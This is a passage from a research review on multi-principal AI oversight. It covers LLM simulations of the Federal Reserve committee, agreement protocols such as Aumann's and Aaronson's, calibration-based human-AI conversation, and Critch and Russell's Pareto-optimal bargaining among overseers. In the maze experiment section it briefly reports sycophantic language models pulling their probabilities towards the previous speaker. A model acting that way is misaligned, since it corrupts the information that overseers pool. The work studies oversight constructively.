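where the sum runs over the possible beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% likely to take a hawkish view, which leads to a vote for a rise 80% of the time, and 40% likely to take a dovish one, which does so 10% of the time. The chance of a vote for a rise is 52%. If the others' answers reduce the hawkish view to 30%, the chance falls to 31%. This would be a natural place to fit the model to real members, but the experiment never estimates these probabilities. It writes a label such as "Strong Dovish" into each prompt, where the other agents can read it too.

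Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the fitting step in *FedSight AI*. They grouped past committee members by features such as hawkishness, region and years of service, and used the three resulting types as voting agents. These agents ran on GPT-4o and received economic data, the Beige Book and the "dot plot", which shows where each real policymaker expects rates to go. An analyst agent supplied the odds of a rise or cut implied by market prices, and an economist agent drafted three options. The best version, which limited each reasoning step to thirty words, correctly predicted the outcomes of 93.75% of the meetings in 2023 and 2024.

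### FedSight's fifteen correct meetings

That percentage is 15 out of 16 meetings. The earlier version without the short steps got 14, so the improvement comes down to one meeting. Two simple rules help to put all three systems' scores in context:

| Simulation | Meetings | Correct | Always predict "no change" | Repeat the last direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
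| Takano and colleagues | 60 | 31 | 30 | 0 |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 9 | 12 |

The zeros come from the choice of meetings. In 2018 the committee alternated between holding the rate and raising it, so a rule of strict alternation would have scored eight out of eight, beating MiniFed. Takano and colleagues deliberately picked meetings at which the decision differed from both the one before and the one after. They also report an F1 score that weights rises, cuts and holds equally. Their system scored 0.48, about twice what always predicting "no change" would score, although it got only one more decision right.

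FedSight clearly beat both rules, and its one error was in the size of a change, not its direction. But the agents could read market odds from two days before each meeting, when traders have usually worked out what is coming, and the dot plot showed them what the policymakers themselves expected. Hou and colleagues did not test how well the market odds would have done alone, which would have been a harder comparison. Their baselines were much weaker. A linear regression got the direction right in only 5 of the 16 meetings, fewer than predicting "no change" every time, and a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) got 10.

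GPT-4o could also have memorized some of the decisions. Its training data ends in October 2023, after six of the sixteen meetings and all four of the rate rises. FedSight got at least nine of the other ten decisions right, compared with seven for always predicting "no change". Memorization cannot explain that result, but market prices could. Hou and colleagues argue that reasoning from the supplied data reduces the memorization problem, but they did not check what the model had memorized.

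Seok and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini's memory with a question about car sales in Cleveland from the Beige Book for September 2018, which it answered correctly. After they told it to forget everything about that meeting, it gave mostly wrong answers. This shows that the model can act as if it has forgotten, but it may still know the answers. The sample prompt for Jerome Powell at the May 2018 meeting leaks information more directly, because it includes the viewpoint "Keep interest rates unchanged", which is what the committee decided.

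### A larger test, before and after the model's cutoff

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. It uses GPT-4o to simulate all twelve voting members, given the economic data available at the time. The members discuss the economy and say what rate they want, then the chair proposes a rate, which the others can vote against. The simulation got the direction of the rate decision right 90.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for always predicting "no change".

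The simulation calculates how far an argument moves each member. A member's belief about the right rate is a bell curve with a width of 25 × (1 − c)/c *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point, where c is the member's confidence. The width is 25 for a member who is 50% confident and about 6 for one who is 80% confident. If both favour 3.5% and hear an argument for 4% that is uncertain by 25 basis points, the less confident member moves halfway, to 3.75%, and the more confident one moves only to about 3.53%.

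Kazinnik and Sinclair found that GPT-4o could recall the decisions of 97.2% of the meetings without any economic data. They argue that the simulation does not rely on this recall, because its average error was similar before the training cutoff (8.2 basis points) and after it (9.1). Nine of its ten largest errors were also at meetings whose decisions the model recalled correctly.

The second argument is good because a model relying on memorized outcomes should do well on famous meetings. The first is weaker than it looks because rates moved less after the cutoff and were easier to predict. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 12.6 basis points over the whole period but only about 8 after the cutoff, slightly better than the simulation. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 18 of the 23 meetings since September 2023, compared with 17 for assuming no change.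 Twenty-three meetings are too few to show that the simulation has no skill, but most of its lead over assuming no change comes from years covered by the model's training data.

Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem. The first two predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June 2026, but the committee held the rate both times. A corrected version of the simulation gets both decisions right, but only in retrospect.

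*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. Helm and Dassori gave GPT-4o mini a searchable collection of each member's speeches, testimony and transcripts, asked the personas about policy, and measured how hawkish their answers were on average. This average correctly predicted 69% of the decisions from 2022 to 2025, compared with 78% for assuming that each decision would repeat the last. For decisions after the model's training cutoff, it did no better than always predicting "no change". The paper also shows that unreleased information can easily leak into such a test. Accuracy rose to 75% when transcripts were filed under the date of the meeting instead of the date of their release five years later.

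### Whether the debates resemble the real ones

A simulation can predict the committee's decisions accurately even if its deliberation is unrealistic. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested this by removing the discussion and combining the agents' initial opinions directly, and the average error fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points. Removing only the economic discussion or the chair's opening raised dissent by about 40%. The debate therefore made the agents agree more but did not make their forecasts more accurate.

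In the other simulations, the agents tended towards "no change" in particular. In MiniFed, most agents favoured a rise before the debates of July and September 2018, but the group then voted to hold. That was right in July and wrong in September. In the simulation by Takano and colleagues, votes for holding the rate rose from 234 out of 420 before the debate to 296 after it, although they conclude that debate reduces their agents' bias towards holding. Assigning different beliefs to the agents did reduce the bias, and debate did improve the F1 score.

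None of these papers compares a simulated discussion with the transcript of the real one. Hou and colleagues compared their simulated statements with the committee's official statements and found a similarity of about 74%, but official statements change so little that copying the previous one might score well. Helm and Dassori tested whether a classifier could tell a persona's sentences from the member's own. The classifier did only slightly better at this than at telling apart two samples of the member's real statements. The personas appear to imitate members' language much better than their votes, since they predicted only 53% of the decisions when they voted directly.

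Comparing agents' votes with recorded votes is a stricter test, because it checks who dissents and when. In 2018 the five members whom MiniFed imitated all voted the same way at every meeting, so none of the splits in its final votes matched a real one. Excluding Janet Yellen, who attended one meeting, the agents matched their real counterparts between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time. FedSight's 90% "agent accuracy" compares the agents' votes with the committee's decision, not with individual members' votes. Kazinnik and Sinclair set their threshold for dissent to reproduce the historical rate of 4% to 8%, so matching that rate is not evidence that their simulation is accurate.

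Two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, dissented at the July 2025 meeting. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), a commentary by a European Central Bank economist, reports that the basic simulation of that meeting had no dissents. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* reports that the simulated committee split the same way as the real one once the researchers added political pressure. This is suggestive, but matching the split after the fact is weaker evidence than forecasting it would have been.

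The July 2026 vote reflects less well on simulation. In April, Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation had classed Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, as a dove. PCBB's *FOMC* (2026) records that in July he joined Beth Hammack and Lorie Logan in voting for a rise, while the other nine members voted to hold. Inflation had risen since April, so Kashkari may have been responding to it, but a good model of a committee should anticipate that kind of change. Human analysts predicted the vote rather well. Cooper's *Fed Preview* (2026) collected 29 forecasts before the meeting. All of them expected a hold, with a firm consensus that Hammack and Logan would dissent, and many analysts also named Kashkari.

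The five-year delay on transcripts would allow a better test, in which researchers simulate the discussion at a meeting whose transcript is still secret, publish the result, and compare it with the transcript when it is released. The language model's training data might include the decision and the published minutes, which summarise the arguments without naming the speakers, but it could not include a record of who said what.

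### Forecasting a committee and serving it

These systems do the prediction part of Direction 22, though not yet very convincingly. They predict the committee's decisions from outside, as a trader or an economist would. The committee never instructs them, and their mistakes don't affect it. A system that served overseers would have to interpret vague instructions, often on questions the overseers had never discussed, whereas the rate committee answers nearly the same question at every meeting, usually by deciding to raise, lower or hold rates.

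Holm-Hadulla makes a related point about the voting model that Kazinnik and Sinclair use as a benchmark. When members disagree about a single number, the median member's choice can beat any alternative in a majority vote. Once they also disagree about something else, such as what to announce about future rates, there may be no choice that beats every alternative. Overseers of an AI system would have to settle many questions at once. They might also have different information, whereas the simulated members all get the same information and differ only in personality.

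Errors would also accumulate. Kazinnik and Sinclair's main test resets the simulation to the real interest rate before every meeting, and Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy is much lower without the reset. A system acting for absent overseers might have to make several decisions before anyone corrected it. The simulation is also least accurate in emergencies. In March 2020 the real committee cut rates by a full percentage point, and the simulated committee's cut was about two-thirds of a point smaller. Overseers would probably care most about emergency decisions, such as whether to shut a system down.

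Kazinnik and Sinclair explore changes in membership, which a model should handle, according to ARCHES. In an imagined slump with high inflation, they replaced four of the twelve members with past hawks or past doves, and the two committees ended the year 1.68 percentage points apart. This result can't be checked against a real event. A member of the Federal Reserve who loses an argument can dissent or resign but cannot start another central bank, so the simulation also doesn't quite cover the case that worried Critch and Krueger, in which a member leaves to build a competing system.

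## Mathematical protocols for reaching agreement on facts

Critch and Krueger's discussion of Direction 23, on moderating disagreements about facts, started from theorems about when two ideal reasoners must come to agree and how much information they must first share. Since 2024, computer scientists have turned these theorems into procedures that ordinary software can follow, with proofs about accuracy as well as agreement.

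### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly end up with different probabilities for the same event, whatever each has learned. The theorem depends on three assumptions.

They need a *common prior*, which means that before either learned anything private, both gave the same probability to every possible state of the world. Each state includes the evidence each person might come across as well as the event itself. They also need to be Bayesian, so that each rules out the states their evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, without bias or error. Finally, their current probabilities (their *posteriors*) must be *common knowledge*, which means that both know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Hearing each other's number once is usually not enough,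 because the number may be new information that changes the listener's own probability.

For example, suppose a fault in an AI system has nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9, and only causes 3 and 4 are dangerous. Alice's test shows whether the cause is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's test shows whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's test works but not its result. The cause is in fact 1. They take turns to state the probability that the fault is dangerous:

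| Speaker | Causes the speaker thinks possible | Stated probability | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | It is not 7, 8 or 9, or she would have said 0 |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | It is one of 1 to 4, or he would have said 0 |
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | It is not 4, or she would now have said 1 |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing new |

Alice persuades Bob by repeating her number, without either of them mentioning a test result. Bob knows that her number would have changed if the cause had been 4, so hearing the same number again is evidence that the cause is not 4.

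In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines Bob putting the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replying that it is 90%. If they meet Aumann's assumptions, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average, though he may land a little above or below. Human arguments do not go like this, and few people enter one expecting to move the other person all the way to their own estimate.

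### How long agreement takes

Aaronson first suspected that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take an absurdly long conversation. The paper shows that it would not. If two people with a common prior take turns to announce their estimates, as Alice and Bob did, they will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most

1 / (δε²)

messages. The limit is the same however much the two people know. Aaronson remarks that the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could talk for an hour about whether unchecked warming will raise sea levels by 30 centimetres by 2100, and then agree to within 1/4 with probability 3/4. For that degree of agreement, the limit is 64 messages.

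This is because a Bayesian cannot predict which way their own estimate will move next. So while the two still disagree by more than ε, their estimates follow a random walk between 0 and 1 with steps of about ε, and such a walk reaches one end after roughly 1/ε² steps.

Critch and Krueger report the result as agreement to within ε after exchanging 1/ε² bits. Aaronson's abstract gives "order 1/ε²" bits, with high probability, so the ARCHES figure leaves out the chance of failure, δ, and an unknown constant. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the ARCHES figure is 100 bits, while Aaronson's theorem allows up to 1,000 messages, each an exact number that could take any number of bits to write down. Aaronson's limit for two-bit messages, in which people say only "high", "medium" or "low", is about three million messages. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant, and real exchanges might be far shorter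 than the worst case, but Aaronson does not prove that 100 bits are enough.

In these protocols, computing a message is harder than sending it. Aaronson's method for reasoners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When δ and ε are both 0.1, this expression equals a billion, and Aaronson calls the method impractical.

The probability of success also depends on the shared prior. If both people start with the same mistaken prior, their expectation that they will agree can also be wrong. Aaronson explicitly studies only whether people agree with each other, and treats whether their beliefs are true as irrelevant.

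Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that attention should therefore return to why people's priors differ. This seems relevant to AI risk, where experts have failed to converge after long discussions, although bias and distrust could also explain that failure.

### When people start from different beliefs

Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* (2013) extends Aumann's theorem to people whose priors differ. For each of two people, Hellman collects every prior that would account for the beliefs they could now hold, then finds the closest pair of priors, one from each collection. The *prior distance*, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two priors give to any event. If the two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors can differ by at most d. When d is zero, this is Aumann's theorem.

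People can start with different beliefs and still have a prior distance of zero. In Hellman's example there are eight possible states. One person gives the first six a probability of 1/9 each and the last two 1/6 each. The other gives the first four 1/16 each and the last four 3/16 each. The first person then learns whether the true state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and the second learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each person had considered the states within each of their own groups equally likely, so both now believe exactly what they would have believed if they had started by giving every state 1/8. They therefore cannot agree to disagree. Hellman also shows that further information can only reduce the prior distance, and that enough of it brings the distance to zero.

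A limit in percentage points, though, is least helpful to overseers of a dangerous system where the stakes are highest. With a prior distance of 0.05, one overseer could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%. These estimates fall within Hellman's limit but differ by a factor of 50. The ε in Aaronson's theorem has the same limitation.

Critch and Krueger hoped that someone would derive a version of Hellman's result that a computer could use. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) comes close to this. It treats aligning AI with people as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some AI, have M tasks. For each task, their estimates of some quantity, such as how good an outcome will be, have to come within ε of each other with high probability. The agents need not start with a common prior. They first exchange messages until their beliefs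 are compatible with one, which Hellman's work shows must eventually happen, and then follow Aaronson's procedure.

For one task and two agents, this takes on the order of

D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. In Aaronson's theorem the size of the problem made no difference, so D is the price of doing without a common prior. It can be a very high price, since a task that involves just 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states. In general the order is MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), and going from two agents to five multiplies the second term by about 610. With limited computing power and noisy messages, the cost grows exponentially.

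These are upper limits, and the agents might manage with less communication. Nayebi also proves that some problems need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever the procedure. The number of bits can therefore grow in proportion to the number of tasks and the square of the number of agents, which is a reason to have a small committee settle a few important questions rather than everything. D does not appear in this lower limit, so it does not show that large tasks need as much communication as the upper limits allow.

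I am less sure that agreement is a good description of alignment. Nayebi's criterion is symmetric, so an AI system can meet it equally well by talking the user into the system's estimate or by learning what the user thinks.

### Two secret bits

Perfect reasoners can reach perfect agreement and still leave most of what they know unused. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Alice and Bob each hold one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, from a fair coin toss, and want to know whether the bits differ. Whatever Alice's bit is, Bob's is equally likely to match it, so she puts the probability at one half. Bob does the same for the same reason. Neither learns anything from the other's estimate, because each would have said one half whichever bit they held. Their estimates match and are common knowledge, so they have reached agreement by Aumann's standard.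 Yet if either had read out their bit, the other would have known the answer.

Something similar could easily happen to overseers. Suppose two teams each configure half of an AI system, and the system is safe only if both chose the same setting. Each team knows only its own setting and honestly reports a 50% risk. A moderator that watches for disagreement would find none, because the two reports match.

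Economists have known since 1982 that people can agree without having pooled their information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still listed two questions that Aaronson's result leaves open: when people can reach agreement with a realistic amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. Most work since then addresses one or both questions.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

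A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian reasoning from a correct prior. It can be too weak, since someone who forecasts the average rainfall frequency every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, use a stronger version called *conversation calibration*. Their main example is a doctor and a prediction model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each must be calibrated given what the other has just said. If we take all the days on which the model said v immediately after the doctor said v′, then in each round

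Σ (v − y) = 0

where y is what actually happened on each of those days, for instance 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A Bayesian with a correct prior would satisfy this automatically. But one can satisfy it without any prior, by keeping track of past errors and correcting for them.

There is a new case each day. The model outputs a probability, the doctor replies with another, the model revises its own, and they continue until their probabilities are within ε of each other. Then both observe the outcome.

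The exchange improves accuracy because a calibrated reply that differs from the previous statement has a lower error on average. Suppose that on 100 days the doctor's estimate is 40%, the model's reply is 70%, and the patient has the disease on 70 of those days. Scored by squared error, where 0 is perfect, the doctor's estimates average 0.30 and the model's replies average 0.21. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between them. In general, when calibrated replies differ from the previous statements by more than ε, they lower the average squared error on those days by more than ε². Because the error cannot fall below zero, disagreements larger than ε cannot continue indefinitely.

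Over a long enough series of days, the doctor and the model therefore agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Aaronson proved the same limit for perfect Bayesians. On those days, the final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and the improvement is larger in longer conversations. With ε and δ at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is impractical for a doctor, although it is again a worst case.

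The two can also name the treatment they would choose instead of stating probabilities. They count as agreeing when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the same example.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any existing prediction model conversation-calibrated against any partner. The guarantee requires the doctor to be conversation-calibrated too, which the method cannot ensure. A doctor who gives in too easily, or who refuses to budge whenever the model disagrees, may not meet this condition.

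The procedure extends to larger groups. One party has to be calibrated against each of the others, who need to be calibrated only against that party. An AI system could take this central role as moderator. With n parties, the limit becomes 2n/(ε²δ) rounds.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a different approach to repeated conversations, in which users set rules for the collaboration and an algorithm enforces them by controlling the sets of possible answers the AI offers.

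### When agreement does pool information

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* guarantees that people improve on their first guesses, but not that they do as well as they would by sharing all their information. *Collaborative Prediction* gives two conditions under which they do. First, whenever some model that uses both parties' information can beat a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat a constant guess using only its own information, if only slightly. Second, both parties must make the best use of their own information at every step, given what each has just said. They then end up as accurate as the best model in a chosen class that has both parties' information.

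The two secret bits fail this condition as badly as possible, since they settle the question together but neither gives any information about it alone. Even without this condition, *Collaborative Prediction* shows that, for any common prior, Bayesians who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear formula (a weighted sum) that uses both parties' information. This guarantee applies to the two bits but doesn't help, because the best linear formula for predicting whether two fair bits differ always gives one half.

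Very little is needed to break that deadlock. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice's first bit does matter on its own, moving the probability from 50% to either 70% or 30%. Her estimate therefore reveals the bit. Bob combines it with his own bit and says 85%, 55%, 45% or 15%, which reveals his. Alice then adds her second bit, and the estimate reflects everything that both of them know. If they may say only "yes" or "no", however, Bob's bit is never enough to reverse Alice's answer, so he repeats her answer and she learns nothing. In a quarter of cases they settle on the less likely answer. Exchanging recommended actions can lead to agreement in fewer rounds, but in this example it does so by discarding information.

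In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which two parties immediately agree on the best action but benefit very little from it. If the best possible procedure for such a problem uses 20 bits, the immediate agreement is worth at most about 0.001 out of a possible 1. Waiting for an agreement that further talk would never change guarantees at least that much, but it can take so many rounds that the parties would do far better to read out everything they know.

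Bedaywi and colleagues therefore aim for good decisions rather than agreement. They give an efficient way to design a conversation that leads to a nearly optimal decision whenever a short conversation could. Its length depends on the length of the best such conversation, not on how much the parties have observed, but it can be exponentially longer than the best one. They prove that this gap is unavoidable in general for exactly optimal decisions, unless P = NP. The method also needs a complete description of the problem, including the probability of every pair of observations and the value of every action in each case, and having all this for a new AI system would leave its overseers with little to disagree about.

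### A test with language models

The papers by Collina, Bedaywi, Nayebi and their colleagues are theoretical. Shi and colleagues tested the idea with AI systems, in a task where two agents must get through a six-by-six maze. One agent sees half of the squares and the other sees the rest. At each step, the agents take turns sending messages about the next move over four rounds.

Shi and colleagues first trained small models for the task. Models that exchanged probabilities solved more mazes with each round, while those that exchanged only their preferred move did not steadily improve. Performance collapsed when the researchers made the probabilities too extreme and pulled each one towards the previous speaker's, as happens when a language model is sycophantic. A simple correction, trained on the models' messages and the right moves, recovered nearly all of the loss, but only when it took the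 previous speaker's message into account.

The results were less clear-cut for four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini. Asking for probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini a little and the other three not at all. When the researchers used 100 practice mazes to correct the probabilities, every model's success on 30 new mazes at least doubled. But much of this gain may have come from the design of the mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly less well for GPT-5.

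When the researchers instead let two of the models send their full reasoning, the models solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% when it saw the whole map. Newer models might cope better with long messages. I would not conclude that human overseers should exchange numbers instead of reasons, since they can ask each other questions and check what they are told.

The experiment had no human participants, and I know of no trial in which people used one of these protocols. The guarantees depend on people staying calibrated through repeated rounds with a machine, and it is still an open question whether they can.

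### What overseers would need

These protocols are designed to find the truth, unlike the mediators in the earlier experiments. They could also suit rivals with secrets, because the parties exchange only estimates. But estimates can still reveal secrets. Alice's numbers made both her test result and her secret bit easier to guess, or even certain. An AI developer that shares precise estimates may likewise reveal more than it intends.

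Parties who exchange only numbers under a protocol also do not learn what their disagreement depends on. Overseers who now agree on a 12% risk still do not know which test to run next.

The protocols are a poor fit for Direction 23's scenario, in which two AI developers merge instead of racing. If they merge, nobody finds out who would have won, so the estimates can't be checked against an outcome. There is also no series of similar races from which to learn. Questions about catastrophe have the same problem, since a committee estimating the risk of extinction has no past cases to show how far to trust a member who says 10%.

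The developers would also have a reason to lie, because the likely winner gets more influence over the joint project. The proofs assume that everyone acts in good faith. On questions that come up often, a moderator could correct for a party that always exaggerates, much as Shi and colleagues corrected their distorted messages. But a party could answer honestly for years and then mislead the others on the one question that decides who controls the system. The guarantee in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* doesn't rule this out, because it can fail on a fraction δ of days.

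Overseers could still use such a protocol for routine forecasts, such as whether a new version will fail a particular safety test or how many incidents it will cause in its first month. They would learn the answers within weeks and, over time, whose estimates to trust on such questions. A good record on monthly incidents would be some evidence about a member's judgement of larger dangers, but the theorems do not establish how much.

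## Joint plans for people with different beliefs and values

The aim of Direction 24 is a plan that people will carry out together even when moderation can't settle their disagreement. Groups that used the Habermas Machine voted on statements, but a plan for a shared AI system must also specify what the system will do in situations nobody has seen yet. Critch and Krueger point to existing theory for each of the three subproblems, which concern preferences, beliefs and honesty.

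### Weighing preferences

A plan is *Pareto optimal* when no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs and values. For people who disagree only about values, Critch and Krueger suggest building on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto optimal plan maximises the expected value of a fixed weighted sum,

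w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the utilities, or how much each principal values an outcome, and w₁ and w₂ are how much each principal counts.

Suppose Alice values three plans at 10, 7 and 2, and Bob values them at 2, 7 and 10. With equal weights, the system picks the middle plan, which averages 7 while the others average 6. If Alice gets 80% of the weight, it picks her favourite, by 8.4 to 7. Alice and Bob can therefore bargain over one number, her share of the weight, instead of arguing about every decision. But the theorem doesn't determine that number, and it uses their utilities as reported. If Alice doubled all of hers, her favourite would win even with equal weights.

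### A plan that works like a bet

Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights stop working well once beliefs differ. Critch had produced a first version of the result at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which announced it in *New paper* (2017).

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 0.5 of a cake. If it gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 of a cake. Both prefer the second plan, although their expectations add up to 1.8 cakes and there is only one.

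Critch and Russell proved that Pareto optimal plans generally have some betting of this kind built in. Whenever the robot has to act, it should choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂

where o is everything the robot has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations, and E₁ is the utility that Alice's beliefs now predict for her from that action. P₂(o) and E₂ are the same for Bob. Each principal's weight therefore changes in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights now stand at 9 to 1. If they had shared the same beliefs, the weights would never move, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

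The proof replaces the two principals with a single principal whose identity the robot doesn't know. A weighted coin toss decides whether the robot works for Alice in the world as she describes it, or for Bob in the world as he describes it. A plan is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some weighting of the coin, it is the best plan for a robot that doesn't know how the coin landed. Everything the robot sees is evidence about how the coin landed, and the weights on Alice and Bob change in the same way as the odds do under Bayes' rule.

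Critch and Russell actually make half a cake worth 20 to each person and a whole cake worth only 30, so betting has a cost. The bet is still worth 27 to each of them, compared with 20 for an equal split. The shifted weights lead the robot to carry out the bet:

| Colour seen | Weights (Alice, Bob) | All to Alice | Equal split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9, 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1, 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

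With fixed equal weights, the robot would always split the cake, and no other fixed weighting gives both people 27. Milder disagreement leads to less betting. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour.

Small differences can still add up, because every observation multiplies the weights again. Suppose Alice gives each of twenty independent events a probability of 60% and Bob gives each one 50%. If all twenty happen, Alice ends up with about 38 times Bob's weight.

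### The principal who loses the bet

Critch wrote the paper mainly to help avert arms races, since two nations are more likely to share an AI system if both expect to benefit from the plan for it. But Critch and Russell add that sharing a system works only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after the system has settled their bets.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small version in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and examined what happens to the loser. Their agent crosses a grid representing a frozen lake. One simulated principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes moves fail 20% of the time.

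When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Eight successful moves in a row raised the first principal's relative weight about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. An overseer who is completely certain of something could lose all influence in the same way.

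Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each step. When the ice wasn't slippery, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Their principals couldn't leave because they existed only as beliefs and goals in a program, but a real state could, and it would have the most reason to do so just as its rival gained control of the system.

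The shifting weights also make it less likely that committee members' appetites for risk will average out. With weights of 38 to 1, the plan depends almost entirely on one member's appetite. Accurate predictions may be a sign of good judgement, but they don't show that a member cares about other people's safety. Overseers could guarantee everyone a minimum weight, though the resulting plan might no longer be Pareto optimal.

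### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet only because they disagree about the cake. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to approve of the choice.

In Mongin's example, a poor country can have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a traditional way of life that they dislike. Others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin thinks an observer should give weight to people's preferences only because of the reasons behind them, and these reasons contradict each other, so they don't justify building the bridge. Such cases are common. In the standard theory, whenever two people assign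 different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree on infinitely many choices for contradictory reasons.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Because each is at least 85% sure that he will win, both prefer to fight, and the usual Pareto principle ranks the duel above no duel.

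They propose that society should defer to unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that a society following this rule takes roughly a weighted average of its members' beliefs as well as of their utilities. If it weights the duellists' beliefs equally, it gives each a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so it prefers no duel. With averaged beliefs, the cake bet is worth only 15 to each person, so the robot should split the cake.

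Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) suggest a weaker test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and some single belief must also exist that would make all of them prefer it. Suppose a founder gives a company a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%. Their deal passes because they would still want to share the risk if they agreed on either figure. The cake bet fails because it appeals only to someone with more than a two-thirds chance of being right, and no single belief gives both Alice and Bob such a chance. One practical advantage of the test is that nobody has to find out what the parties really believe.

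Agreeing on a range of possible beliefs may not be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes even when they all have the same set of candidate probabilities.

Critch and Russell want a plan that rivals will sign, whether or not an outsider has reason to approve, so Mongin's objection doesn't refute them. But the overseers' agreement can't be enough to justify launching a dangerous AI system, because the launch affects everyone else too, unlike a bet over a cake, which affects only the two people who agreed to it.

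### Two overseers approve a launch

A launch could closely resemble the duel. Two rival states might both approve a shared system because each is 85% sure it will end up favouring them. Under the tests that Gilboa and the others propose, approval on these grounds would not justify the launch.

These two tests would still miss some dangerous agreements. Suppose two overseers both want to avoid a catastrophe and will approve a launch if the risk is below 1%. One thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is powerful enough to be dangerous, but only a 1% chance that its safeguards would then fail. The other thinks there is only a 2% chance that the system is that powerful, but a 45% chance that its safeguards would then fail. Each calculates a risk of 0.9% and approves the launch. But if the first is right about the system's power and the second is right about its safeguards, the risk is about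 40%. The launch passes both tests because the overseers agree on the probability of catastrophe and both would approve the launch under either one's beliefs.

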